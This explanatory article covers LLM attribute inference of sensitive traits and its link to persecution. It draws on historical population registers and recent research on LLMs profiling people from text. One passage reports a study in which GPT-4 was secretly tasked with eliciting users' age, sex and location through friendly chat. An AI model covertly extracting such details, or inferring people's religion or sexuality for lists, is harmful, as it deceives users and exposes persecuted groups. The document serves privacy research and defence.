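# Preventing AI from inferring sensitive attributes that expose people to persecution

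## What attribute inference is and how it can lead to persecution

Attribute inference means estimating an undisclosed attribute of a person from other data about them. It becomes dangerous when the attribute is sensitive, meaning one such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation that can expose someone to serious harm if others know or assume it. People have always guessed such things about their neighbours. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language, can do so about strangers, in bulk and at little cost.

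A 2021 American case shows that people can be exposed even without an LLM. On 20 July, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops announced the resignation of its top administrator, Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that a Catholic news site had told the conference it had cellphone data that appeared to show Burrill regularly used Grindr, a gay dating app, and visited gay bars. The site, The Pillar, used "commercially available app signal data", according to Carlisle (2021) in *A Catholic Priest's Alleged Grindr Outing and Data Privacy*.

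The data contained no names. According to The Pillar's account, which appears in OUT FRONT Magazine's *Monsignor's Outing Begs Questions about Grindr Privacy*, each record carried a numerical identifier for a mobile device, along with times, places and app usage. The Pillar then looked for a device whose movements matched Burrill's. Gizmodo reported that the device it found had sent Grindr signals almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020 from Burrill's office, a residence that the conference owned and conference events in other cities. Grindr denied any improper data collection and told reporters that it had stopped selling location data in April 2020, according to the Star Observer. The Pillar noted that apps collect such signals after users consent, but it is hard to believe that Burrill agreed to this use of his data. The privacy scholar Alvaro Bedoya told Religion News Service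 that such cases would only multiply.

### Inference, disclosure, memorisation and identification

The Pillar treated a man's app use and visits to bars as evidence about his private life, which is attribute inference. His app use served as a proxy, an observable feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. The Pillar also matched a numbered device to him, which is deanonymisation, or linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity. Deanonymisation is a form of identification, which means establishing which named person a face, account or record belongs to. Attribute inference and identification can each happen without the other. A face recognition system can name the person in a photograph without estimating anything about their beliefs, and an LLM can estimate the religion of an anonymous essayist without identifying the writer.

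Inference also differs from disclosure. A person who tells a friend, a doctor or an app about their religion has disclosed it, and the danger is that the recipient passes it on. Discretion and encryption help prevent that, but they help much less against inference, because the sensitive fact need not be anywhere in the data. A model can use ten years of someone's posts on other subjects to infer their religion, even if they have never written about it.

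Inference is also easy to confuse with memorisation, where a model repeats a passage from its training data, perhaps one containing somebody's address. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes them by the model's role. A model acts as a data store when it repeats training data and as an inference engine when it infers an attribute. The paper adds a third role, that of a search engine, for models that go online and gather facts that are public but scattered, such as a transgender person's former name. Deleting a person's records from the training data removes something the model could repeat, but leaves its general knowledge of how different groups of people live and write. Inference needs only that knowledge and some new text, so it can put people at risk even if they have never used the model.

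Research on AI and privacy has mostly been about other problems. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on the subject, published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data and 43.6% were about the exposure of users' conversations through the companies that hold them. About 77 papers (5.8%) were about attribute inference, and 0.2% were about aggregation. Many of the attribute inference papers covered techniques that predate LLMs.

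These shares are rough. An LLM sorted the papers and agreed with human labels on 96% of a 50-paper sample, and that error rate could noticeably change the share of a small category. Mireshghallah and Li also counted one well-known topic, "attribute inference attacks" that recover facts about people in a model's training data, as training-data leakage. They left out papers on older statistical methods and, by covering only eight conferences, most work by lawyers and social scientists. Still, the gap between 5.8% and 92% is too wide for these choices to account for.

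### Five steps from data to harm

An inference on its own hurts nobody. It does harm as part of a chain:

1. Someone gathers data about people, such as posts, photographs or location records.
2. A person or a model infers a sensitive attribute from the data.
3. Someone ties the result to a named person.
4. Someone compiles the names into a list. If an authority keeps the list, and it records the attribute or allows sorting by it, the list is a register.
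5. Someone acts on the list, with anything from dismissal or blackmail to arrest or murder.

The order of the steps can vary, and some cases skip one. When people post under their own names, the data already identifies them before anyone else looks at it. The Pillar didn't need a list because it had a single target.

AI cuts the cost of inference more than the cost of any other step. Before LLMs, anyone who wanted to estimate religion from text had to collect labelled examples and train a model for that one purpose, or pay people to read the text. Mireshghallah and Li point out that people with little technical expertise can now do it with a ready-made model. Gathering data and attaching names have also become cheaper, and the two researchers estimate that an LLM can compile dispersed personal information for less than a dollar per task. Making the list then takes little extra work, because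 a model that can label one profile can label a hundred thousand, and its output is already in a form that a spreadsheet can sort.

Acting on the list is the step that AI changes least, because arrests and mob attacks still require people. But a small police unit that once had to rely on informers and chance can do far more damage if it knows whom to look for and where they live.

### Measures of accuracy

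Several measures describe how often these inferences are right, and they are easy to mix up. A classifier here is a model that gives each person a score for how likely they are to have the attribute. Its AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that it scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC does not depend on the size of the group, it is useful for comparing classifiers but does not measure how many of the names on a list belong there.

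A classifier's precision is the share of the people it flags who really have the attribute. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the attribute. If the attribute is rare, people without it outnumber people with it so heavily that even a modest error rate can make most of the flags wrong. The same classifier can therefore have good precision in a setting where the attribute is common and very low precision across a whole city.

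A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears among people with the attribute than among people without it. A signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information. Even a ratio of 5 may be weak evidence about any one person when the attribute is rare. Several signals together can be much stronger evidence than any of them alone.

Attribute inference can be dangerous even when its precision is low. A list that is mostly wrong may be of little use to a prosecutor who must convince an independent court, but police who can extract a confession can still use it, and so can vigilantes. OpenGlobalRights' *"AI gaydar" and the consequences for Queer privacy in Africa* argues that errors in software that claims to detect sexual orientation extend the danger to anyone it wrongly singles out.

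### Persecution in law and in numbers

International criminal law treats mistakes the same way, at least as prosecutors read it. The Rome Statute of 1998 is the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity. Article 7 of the consolidated text (International Criminal Court, 2021) defines persecution as an "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", contrary to international law, because of a group's identity. The grounds are political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious or gender, or any other ground universally recognised as impermissible under international law.

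The deprivation counts as the crime of persecution only if it is connected with another act on the Statute's list, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment, or with another crime that the court can try. It must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a state's or organisation's policy, and the perpetrator must know of the attack. A man who decides on his own to beat up a neighbour he takes for an apostate has therefore committed assault but not persecution, though a militia that carries out such beatings street by street, as policy, may well have committed persecution.

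The grounds do not explicitly include sexual orientation, but the court's prosecutor has adopted a policy that covers people attacked because they seem to be gay. In the passages that Just Security quotes, it is enough that the perpetrator "perceives the person as a member" of the targeted group, even if that perception is false. The policy guides prosecutors but does not bind judges.

Asylum law defines persecution more broadly, in a way closer to the everyday sense, and does not require a systematic attack. EUAA's *Jurisprudence related to LGBTIQ Applicants in International Protection* (2026), a fact sheet from the EU's asylum agency, cites a Berlin court that also extended protection to people whom others merely perceive as LGBTIQ. By the agency's count, 65 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations, 63 by law and 2 in practice. About half of them are African countries (33) and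 about a third are Asian (21), while Oceania has six and the Americas have five. Sex between women is also a crime in 42 of the 65. In 12 countries, the death penalty is prescribed or possible in at least some jurisdictions. GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* lists seven of these as having laws that prescribe it and five as having unclear laws. According to the EUAA, authorities reportedly enforce it in Iran, northern Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Somalia and Yemen.

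Such counts are only a rough guide to danger. Courts in Belgium and Lithuania have held that a criminal law does not by itself prove a well-founded fear of persecution, since much depends on enforcement and on the individual. People can also be in danger where no such law exists. The EUAA describes a French case about an applicant from Guatemala, which has no such law but has widespread violence and a climate of impunity.

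Counts of countries with laws against apostasy, the abandonment of one's religion, vary even more with the definition. Humanists International's *General Introduction* to its 2025 Freedom of Thought Report names nine countries where apostasy is punishable by death in all or part of the territory: Afghanistan, Brunei, Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Mauritania, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Including blasphemy raises the total to 12, according to Humanists UK's *'Traditional values' and 'religious freedom' used to erode human rights* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found apostasy laws in 22 countries, but its count includes restrictions on conversion and penalties as mild as the loss of an inheritance. The US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF, 2023) found 46 countries with some kind of anti-conversion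 law but only seven laws that make apostasy itself a crime. The commission looked at national laws, so penalties that apply in only part of a country probably explain some of the difference.

The commission also found seven laws that require governments to record religion on identity documents in a way that restricts conversion. A state with such a law already has a register of religion, but no list of the people who have privately stopped believing in the religion on their card. Attribute inference could help to create that list.

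### Possible adversaries

The most obvious adversary is a hostile state, which can demand data, match it against identity records and send the police. OpenGlobalRights reports that police in Egypt use dating apps to entrap gay people. Egypt has no law that expressly bans same-sex acts, and the authorities rely on general criminal provisions instead, as a French asylum court noted in a case the EUAA cites. Some governments have built or bought systems that sort whole populations by ethnicity or religion.

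States often act through contractors, who may hold the data or run the models. Such an arrangement requires little. In the Burrill case, The Pillar got its data from a vendor and hired a consulting firm to authenticate it, and a ministry could do the same with a larger budget.

Private vigilantes may gain the most from AI inference, since few of them ever had analysts. People used violence or threats to enforce religious norms in 94 countries in 2023, up from 76 a year earlier, according to Humanists UK's *Freedom to leave or change religion under growing threat, Pew data shows* (2026), which summarises the Pew study *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023* (Majumdar and Jacobs, 2026). Vigilantes can also be relatives. A Belgian court recently granted refugee status to a Moroccan applicant largely because his family did not tolerate homosexuality,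 according to the EUAA.

The hardest adversary to plan for is a future government. ILGA World's *Pride Month*, an update from a federation of LGBTI organisations, reports that the number of countries criminalising same-sex acts has risen for the first time in almost a decade. Burkina Faso passed its first such law in 2025, and Trinidad and Tobago reversed an earlier decriminalisation. A dating profile that someone in Burkina Faso wrote in 2024 was not evidence of a crime then, but the same text could be now. Data that people gave up for harmless reasons can outlast the government that made it safe to share. In Europe in the 1940s, for example, occupiers took over population registers that earlier officials had kept for ordinary administration.

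## How population registers were used to persecute people

When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch officials already had a record of nearly everyone in the country. Municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1938 each resident had a separate card, and people had to report every change of address or marital status. Cards also listed membership in a Jewish congregation, according to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes 2009), a Dutch study of how much registration contributed to the killing of Jews.

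The people who built the Dutch registration system had ordinary aims. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936), H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistical office, and Jacob Lentz, the inspector of the population registers, described a population register as "a collection of paper people" from which the authorities could learn whatever they wanted about a person. Two years later Methorst wrote that the new system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", and promised that it would simplify municipal administration and improve social research. Seltzer and Anderson (2001) quote this in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, their survey of how governments have misused population data.

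### The 1941 registration and the identity card

The occupiers first planned to have municipalities compile a list of Jews from the existing cards. Lentz advised against it. The cards showed who belonged to a congregation, but the Nazi definition of a Jew depended on grandparents, and tracing everyone's ancestry through older records would have taken years. So in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality and fill in a 20-question form. About 160,800 people did so, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as fully Jewish.

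Very few people stayed away. According to Tammes, many assumed that the authorities could easily find the same facts in government files or the congregations' records, and that neighbours and colleagues already knew them. The old register therefore helped the occupiers even though it didn't contain the information they wanted.

Lentz also designed a new identity card. Before the war, identity papers were optional for Dutch people, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. From 1941 everyone aged 15 or over needed a card with a photograph and a fingerprint, and cards for Jews had a black "J" on both sides. DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd* reports that German experts considered the new card much harder to forge than Germany's own. Lentz's office in The Hague kept a receipt for every card, with the holder's photograph and signature, so the police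 could quickly check whether a card was genuine. Forgers still found ways around these checks. Alice Cohn, a Jewish graphic artist who had fled Germany in 1936, saved hundreds of people by swapping photographs and altering details on cards.

### From lists to deportations

Municipal clerks marked the cards of Jews and attached a clip to each so that they could find it quickly. They sent the registration forms to The Hague, where Lentz's office counted them with a rented Hollerith punched-card machine. The office also used typists from the Jewish Council, which the occupiers had set up to carry out their orders, to produce two copies of a card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that would organise the deportations.

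This took months, which was too slow for the German security police. They began demanding lists directly from municipalities, province by province, as early as January 1941, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). Addresses went out of date, so the Germans demanded new lists in 1942. Most provinces received the order in June, and their municipalities had until 15 July to supply an alphabetical list of Jewish residents with exact addresses, in German and in five copies.

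In mid-July 1942, trains began to leave the transit camp at Westerbork for the death camps. The Germans drew up the deportation lists from the register of Jews, and the Jewish Council saw each list only a day before people had to report, according to the Arolsen Archives. Most people received a summons at their registered address or had police come to the door. From September 1942, about half of those summoned in Amsterdam refused to report. The city's police then went out in the evenings with the addresses and took thousands of people from their homes.

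The register also let officials check what people had told them. In March 1942 Lentz, on German orders, told mayors to search the cards for Jews who had not registered as Jewish, looking for membership of a Jewish congregation, Jewish-sounding names and blood relatives of known Jews. Tammes could not establish how many people this exposed. A second check probably did more damage. According to the 1941 forms, 18,886 Jews had non-Jewish spouses, which would have exempted them from deportation. Lentz's office thought the number implausibly high, and the occupiers made these couples declare their marriages again. By the end of November 1942 only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the count, thousands more might have qualified for the exemption.

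On 27 March 1943 a resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus attacked the Amsterdam registry. The group forged identity cards, and checking them against the register could expose the forgeries. Nine members dressed as police officers overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured fuel over the papers and set off explosives. The fire destroyed only 15% of the data, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. But the registry was unusable for a long time, and sympathetic clerks used the mess to insert false entries. Someone betrayed the group, and the Germans shot twelve people in early July.

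The attack came late, since the Germans had deported most of their Dutch victims by that spring. It also left the central files in The Hague intact. The Royal Air Force bombed those files in April 1944 at the request of the Dutch underground, destroying most of the original 1941 forms. The raid killed 59 employees. Some of them had been secretly tampering with documents to sabotage the identity checks, according to the Anne Frank House.

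### Death rates in the Netherlands, Belgium and France

A much larger share of the Jewish population died in the Netherlands than in the neighbouring countries. The figures below come from *The Netherlands*, Griffioen and Zeller's essay comparing the three countries. The last column shows how many of the deported Jews the country's own police had arrested.

| Country | Jewish population | Deaths | Share who died | Deportees arrested by local police |
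|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% | 1 in 4 |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | over 25,000 | 38% | 1 in 6 |
| France | about 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% | 2 in 3 |

The historian J. C. H. Blom attributed the Dutch figure above all to an efficient bureaucracy, with nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge cards. Seltzer and Anderson also consider the register important, arguing that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews because more of them avoided registration. Croes found no such difference between German and Dutch Jews outside Amsterdam, but this doesn't settle the matter because the registration lists Croes used leave out anyone who never registered.

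Tammes tested the idea on 21 areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, grouped by whether they registered Jews before deporting or killing them, did so late or only in part, or did not do so at all. If registers were decisive, the death rate among Jews should fall from the first group to the last. Instead it rose by about 10.6 percentage points per group, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.196). Fewer than 10% of Jews died in Denmark, which had no register of Jews, but at least 90% died in Lithuania and Estonia, which had no general register of them. Among the areas that did register Jews first, the death rate ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek city under Bulgarian rule.

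Survival also varied widely within the Netherlands, although every municipality registered Jews in much the same way. Croes calculates that 25% of registered Jews survived in Amsterdam and 52% in Enschede. The province of Zeeland was the first to begin listing Jews, in June 1940, and had the highest survival rate.

These comparisons show that a register was neither necessary nor sufficient for mass murder. But Croes goes too far in ruling out registration as an explanation for the low national survival rate. A factor that is the same everywhere can raise the number of deaths in both Enschede and Amsterdam, even though it cannot explain why survival was higher in Enschede. The method of killing also differed across the 21 areas. In much of eastern Europe, squads shot people close to home, and local collaborators pointed out the victims. A card index would have added little there. In the Netherlands,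 the Germans summoned people by name and sent police to particular addresses, and Tammes accepts that the register supplied those names and addresses.

Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on other causes. In the Netherlands, the German police had almost complete control of the deportations. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, then cancelled them one by one, so many people waited instead of hiding. In Belgium, violent raids drove Jews into hiding early. The French government helped with mass arrests at first, but after protests from the church, it refused to continue them on a large scale from October 1942. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943.

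Croes adds that the police in some regions hunted fugitives with unusual ferocity. Croes estimates that police in the Netherlands caught at least 12,000 of about 28,000 Jews in hiding, compared with at most 8,240 of a similar number in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch share was closer to a third, because some people on the punishment lists had been arrested for breaking other rules, such as the curfew, rather than for hiding.

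Belgium also had a register of Jews. Antwerp temporarily hired 40 extra staff to update it every day with changes from the population register, and about 65% of the city's Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels. Tammes cites the historian Lieven Saerens, who partly blames Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews. Others point to its police, who were more willing to help with the arrests. The two explanations are compatible, because a list of addresses is most dangerous where people are willing to use it to make arrests.

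### France and René Carmille

France had last asked about religion in a census in 1872, so in 1940 nobody knew how many Jews lived there. The authorities had to order Jews to register, and one official suspected that about a tenth had not. A police department in Paris then kept the register up to date, but records in the provinces were less accurate. Tammes doubts that these gaps explain much of France's higher survival rate.

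The role of René Carmille, who led the French statistical service during the war, is disputed. Seltzer and Anderson count him among officials who used the occupation to propose ambitious new data collection that put Jews at further risk. They attribute this to careerism and professional zeal. Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* instead portrays Carmille as a saboteur who made sure that his machines never punched the answers about Jewish identity. Carmille joined the resistance and died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945. He may have first promoted the data collection and later obstructed it. Either way, his conduct cannot explain why most French Jews survived, since the police had their own files.

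A 1978 French law prohibited storing personal data in computers if it revealed, even indirectly, someone's racial origins, religious or political opinions, or trade union membership. The law allowed exceptions, such as when the person expressly consented. The Netherlands removed religion from its census and population register soon after the war.

### Police lists of homosexual men in Germany

In the late nineteenth century, German police began listing men they suspected of having sex with other men. Sex between men was a crime under Paragraph 175 of the criminal code, but enforcement was uneven, and in the 1920s the Berlin police largely tolerated the city's gay bars. In October 1934 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, ordered forces across the country to send in their lists. The regime broadened Paragraph 175 in 1935 and in 1936 created a central office to combat homosexuality and abortion.

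According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, courts convicted more than 50,000 men under the law during the Nazi period, and between 5,000 and 15,000 men went to concentration camps. It is unclear how many of them the police found through the old lists, since they also got many names from denunciations and brutal interrogations. West Germany kept the Nazi version of the law until 1969, so such a list could still endanger men after the regime ended.

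### Japanese Americans and the US census

In 1942 the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes, mostly on the West Coast, and interned them. The 1940 census had asked about race, and the Census Bureau published its first special figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It later gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. In late February 1942 the bureau sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the operation.

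None of this required names. Seltzer and Anderson use the term "mesodata" for statistics that cover such small areas that they can guide an operation on the ground. If soldiers know that 30 members of a group live on a block, they can find those people by knocking on doors. The bureau had promised to keep individual answers confidential, and releasing such counts arguably kept to the letter of that promise.

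In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had found no definitive evidence that the bureau had also released individual records, but they found it in 2007. In August 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after the request. This was legal because a wartime act of March 1942 had suspended census confidentiality. But even before that act reached Congress, the bureau's director had said he was willing to hand over individual information. The internment was already under way by 1943, so the documented release of names did not cause it, and the block maps helped the army more.

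### Rwandan identity cards

Belgian colonial officials registered Rwandans as Hutu or Tutsi in the 1930s, which fixed categories that had been much more fluid. They favoured the Tutsi at first and switched their support to the Hutu in 1959. The register and identity cards stayed in use through this change and after independence in 1962. By 1994 local offices were sending the capital monthly population counts by ethnicity and annual lists of residents.

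During the Rwandan genocide, which began in April 1994, soldiers and militias set up roadblocks, demanded people's identity cards and killed those whose cards said "Tutsi". At least half a million people died in about 100 days. The cards were most useful where the killers did not know their victims, since neighbours in the villages often knew who was Tutsi. The historian Alison Des Forges documented that killers also judged people without papers by their appearance, and that some Hutu died because they looked Tutsi. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that the population register helped with the planning and the killing, but note that nobody has yet worked out its exact role. Rwanda later removed ethnicity from its identity cards, but Chinese cards still state it.

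### Rohingya and Afghan data in 2021

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi government and the UN refugee agency registered them from 2018 and issued the cards they needed to get aid. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar data on at least 830,000 people so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Refugees said nobody had told them their data would be shared in this way. The UN agency replied that it had explained the purpose and obtained consent.

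People lost control of their data and lived in fear. Some hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return, although Human Rights Watch found no one among them whom the authorities had sent back by force. Myanmar's army, which seized full power in February 2021, could use the data to find or exclude people who return, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The Intercept reported that when the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they seized American handheld devices for scanning irises and fingerprints. US forces had used them to identify insurgents and check local employees. It was unclear how much the Taliban could learn from the devices, which relied partly on remote databases. But in 2022 German researchers from the Chaos Computer Club bought a similar device online, and it contained data on 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

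The Taliban killed former soldiers and police officers. Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that the Taliban had found some of their targets through employment records the old government left behind. Harm from ordinary personnel files is therefore documented, while harm from the captured scanners remains mostly a fear. News coverage concentrated on the scanners, but a payroll list with names and home villages can be read without special equipment.

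### From registers to inference

Most of these records began with a harmless purpose, such as planning, paying salaries or distributing aid. The clearest exception is the German police lists, which were meant from the start to control the men on them. The danger grew when an occupation, a war or a new government changed what officials could do with the data. Seltzer and Anderson judge that careerism and professional zeal often motivated the twentieth-century officials they studied more than ideology did. This section covers only cases of persecution, and many countries have kept registers for generations without using them this way.

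Existing records also sped up persecution. The Dutch deportations began about 18 months after the registration order, and the US Census Bureau took only two days to publish its first figures. Laws and institutions rarely change quickly enough to stop persecution this fast once it has started.

Still, a register depends on someone asking a question and recording the answer, which gives people a chance to interfere. In Athens, Rabbi Elia Barzilai refused to give a list of the city's Jews to the Germans, who had to order people to register instead. In Copenhagen, Jewish leaders moved their community's records into state archives in September 1943, and the Germans found few names and addresses when they carried out raids to look for them. Many Danish Jews also survived because a warning leaked in time and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat.

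Persecutors who lacked a list have often resorted to inference. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, SS men without lists of names seized men on the street and deported those who were circumcised. Lentz also inferred from a proxy when he searched for Jewish-sounding names. But these methods required an officer or a clerk to check one person or card at a time.

AI removes much of the labour of compiling such a list. A model can infer sensitive attributes from data that people left behind for other reasons, so they cannot refuse to answer and may not learn that anyone wanted to know. Destroying the list may not protect them for long, because whoever has the data can run the model again. The list will usually contain more mistakes than the Dutch register did, because people signed the 1941 forms as truthful, whereas a model's inferences are only guesses.

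## Inferring attributes from text

People who write online leave evidence about themselves in the subjects they choose, their dialect, the names they mention, the holidays they keep and the routines they describe. Most of these clues are weak on their own, but they add up over years of posts.

Writers are bad at noticing what an LLM can infer about them from their text. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked them which of eight attributes an LLM could infer from each text. The participants' answers were only a little better than chance.

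Suppose that 1 in 100 members of a British cycling forum live in Edinburgh. One member mentions having 2 January off as a bank holiday, calls sea fog "haar" and grumbles every August about crowded buses. Suppose also that the likelihood ratios of these signals are 10, 8 and 10, meaning that the holiday comes up 10 times as often among members in Edinburgh as among the rest, and so on. Before anyone reads the posts, the odds that this member lives in Edinburgh are 1 to 99. Multiplying by each ratio gives 10 to 99, then 80 to 99, then 800 to 99, which is a probability of about 89%. The true figure is somewhat lower, though still far above 1%, because the holiday and the word both point to Scotland in general, so the second adds less once a reader has noticed the first.

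An LLM has learned from its training text that these things go together, so it doesn't need to do this arithmetic explicitly. It can use the same general knowledge to guess an age, a job or a religion, without a separate classifier for each.

### The formal task

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the task formally. A dataset $D$ contains pairs $(u, t)$, where $u$ is a user and $t$ is the text that the user wrote. The attacker wants to know $k$ attributes, such as age and city. Each user has a vector of true values, $y_u = (y_u^{(1)}, \ldots, y_u^{(k)})$. The attacker puts the text into a question $P(t)$ and gives it to a model $M$, which returns a guess for each attribute:

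$$\hat{y}_u = M(P(t))$$

The attacker then looks for the model and the question that give the most correct guesses per user on average:

$$\max_{M,\,P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,t)\sim D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_u^{(j)} = y_u^{(j)}\right)\right]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong. In the forum example, $t$ is everything the member has posted, the only attribute is the city, and the model scores 1 if it answers "Edinburgh" and the member lives there.

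Accuracy on one attribute is the share of users for whom the model guesses it correctly. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, while top-3 accuracy counts a success if any of three guesses is right. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a user in Qatar. A model that guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, fails on top-1 accuracy but succeeds on top-3.

Accuracy is a poor measure of danger when an attribute is rare. If 3% of users belong to a persecuted minority, a model that never labels anyone as a member is 97% accurate and exposes nobody. A model that correctly identifies half of the members and wrongly flags many other users would be less accurate but far more dangerous.

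### The first large study

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive test of how well general-purpose LLMs infer personal attributes from text. The researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal things about themselves. They labelled eight attributes by hand, recording how certain they were and how hard each one was to infer, and kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". They then gave the comments to nine LLMs and asked for three guesses per attribute.

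GPT-4 did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 85.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 95.2%. Its top-1 accuracy varied a good deal by attribute:

| Attribute | GPT-4's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2, an openly available model, reached 51% overall and the largest 66%.

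The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the dataset. They estimate that an LLM does such work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast, which implies about half an hour for the whole dataset. The speed and low cost matter more than the accuracy, since a patient human reader could have drawn most of the same conclusions about any one person.

The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, because the labels were the researchers' own inferences from the profiles and no user confirmed them. The researchers had about two usable labels per profile out of a possible eight, and the score leaves out attributes they could not work out. They had also rated about a quarter of their original labels as very easy, often because the user had more or less stated the fact. The study therefore doesn't show that an LLM can work out 85% of the facts about a random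 Reddit user.

Staab and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could elicit revealing details through conversation. They gave GPT-4 the hidden task of learning a user's age, sex and location while chatting pleasantly. The users were simulated and had been instructed not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, GPT-4's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users.

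### Newer models

Staab and colleagues did not publish their dataset because real profiles are sensitive. Many later studies use SynthPAI, a public collection of over 7,800 Reddit-style comments that LLMs wrote in the role of invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to infer attributes from these comments, with success rates between 86.7% and 88.7%. The simplest method, which puts a person's whole comment history into one prompt as Staab and colleagues did, scored highest.

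Khan and colleagues then tested inference on 93,591 real Reddit comments by 208 users, after removing comments in which people directly disclosed the answer. Their own method still correctly inferred age for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. It also recorded the posts each inference relied on, typically about 3% of what the person had written. Deleting those posts lowered the success rate much more than deleting the same number at random. Someone who writes carefully for years can therefore still reveal such attributes in a handful of posts, but editing those few posts could help.

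Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a better way to check a model's guesses because their participants had described themselves in a survey. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that stated a person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to guess personal attributes from the remaining messages. They report weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of each group's members and puts fewer other people in the group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer.

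The errors followed stereotypes. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Stronger models also make confident mistakes like these. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models misjudged an author's age, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about users that earned high scores ranged from 90% for languages used to 45% for family make-up.

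GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, so the best current models may well do better than these results. But SynthPAI can show little further improvement, and some of the remaining errors involve people who don't fit the pattern, which a more capable model cannot always correct.

### Which tests cover sensitive attributes

Most of this research leaves out the attributes that people are persecuted for. The table covers the main collections of text by human or invented authors, including RedDust, which *SPARC* (2026) describes as a set of more than 300,000 labelled Reddit users.

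| Collection | Attributes tested | Religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit profiles of Staab and colleagues | Age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income, relationship status | None |
| SynthPAI | The same eight | None |
| RedDust | Age, gender, profession, hobby, family status | None |
| Reddit histories of Khan and colleagues | Age, sex | None |
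| ChatGPT histories of Zaman and Garimella | Age, gender, country; for 212 Indian users also religion, education, income and vote | Religion |

For religion, the model scored a weighted F1 of 0.71 on the ChatGPT histories of those 212 users. If 80% of them were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71, so the figure is weak evidence that the model could pick out members of a minority. Zaman and Garimella also collected their participants' castes but chose not to test whether the model could infer them, because they feared legitimising the practice.

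There is more evidence about political views, for which people are also persecuted. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Reddit and a debating site. Both reliably identified people's political alignment, even from discussions that weren't explicitly political.

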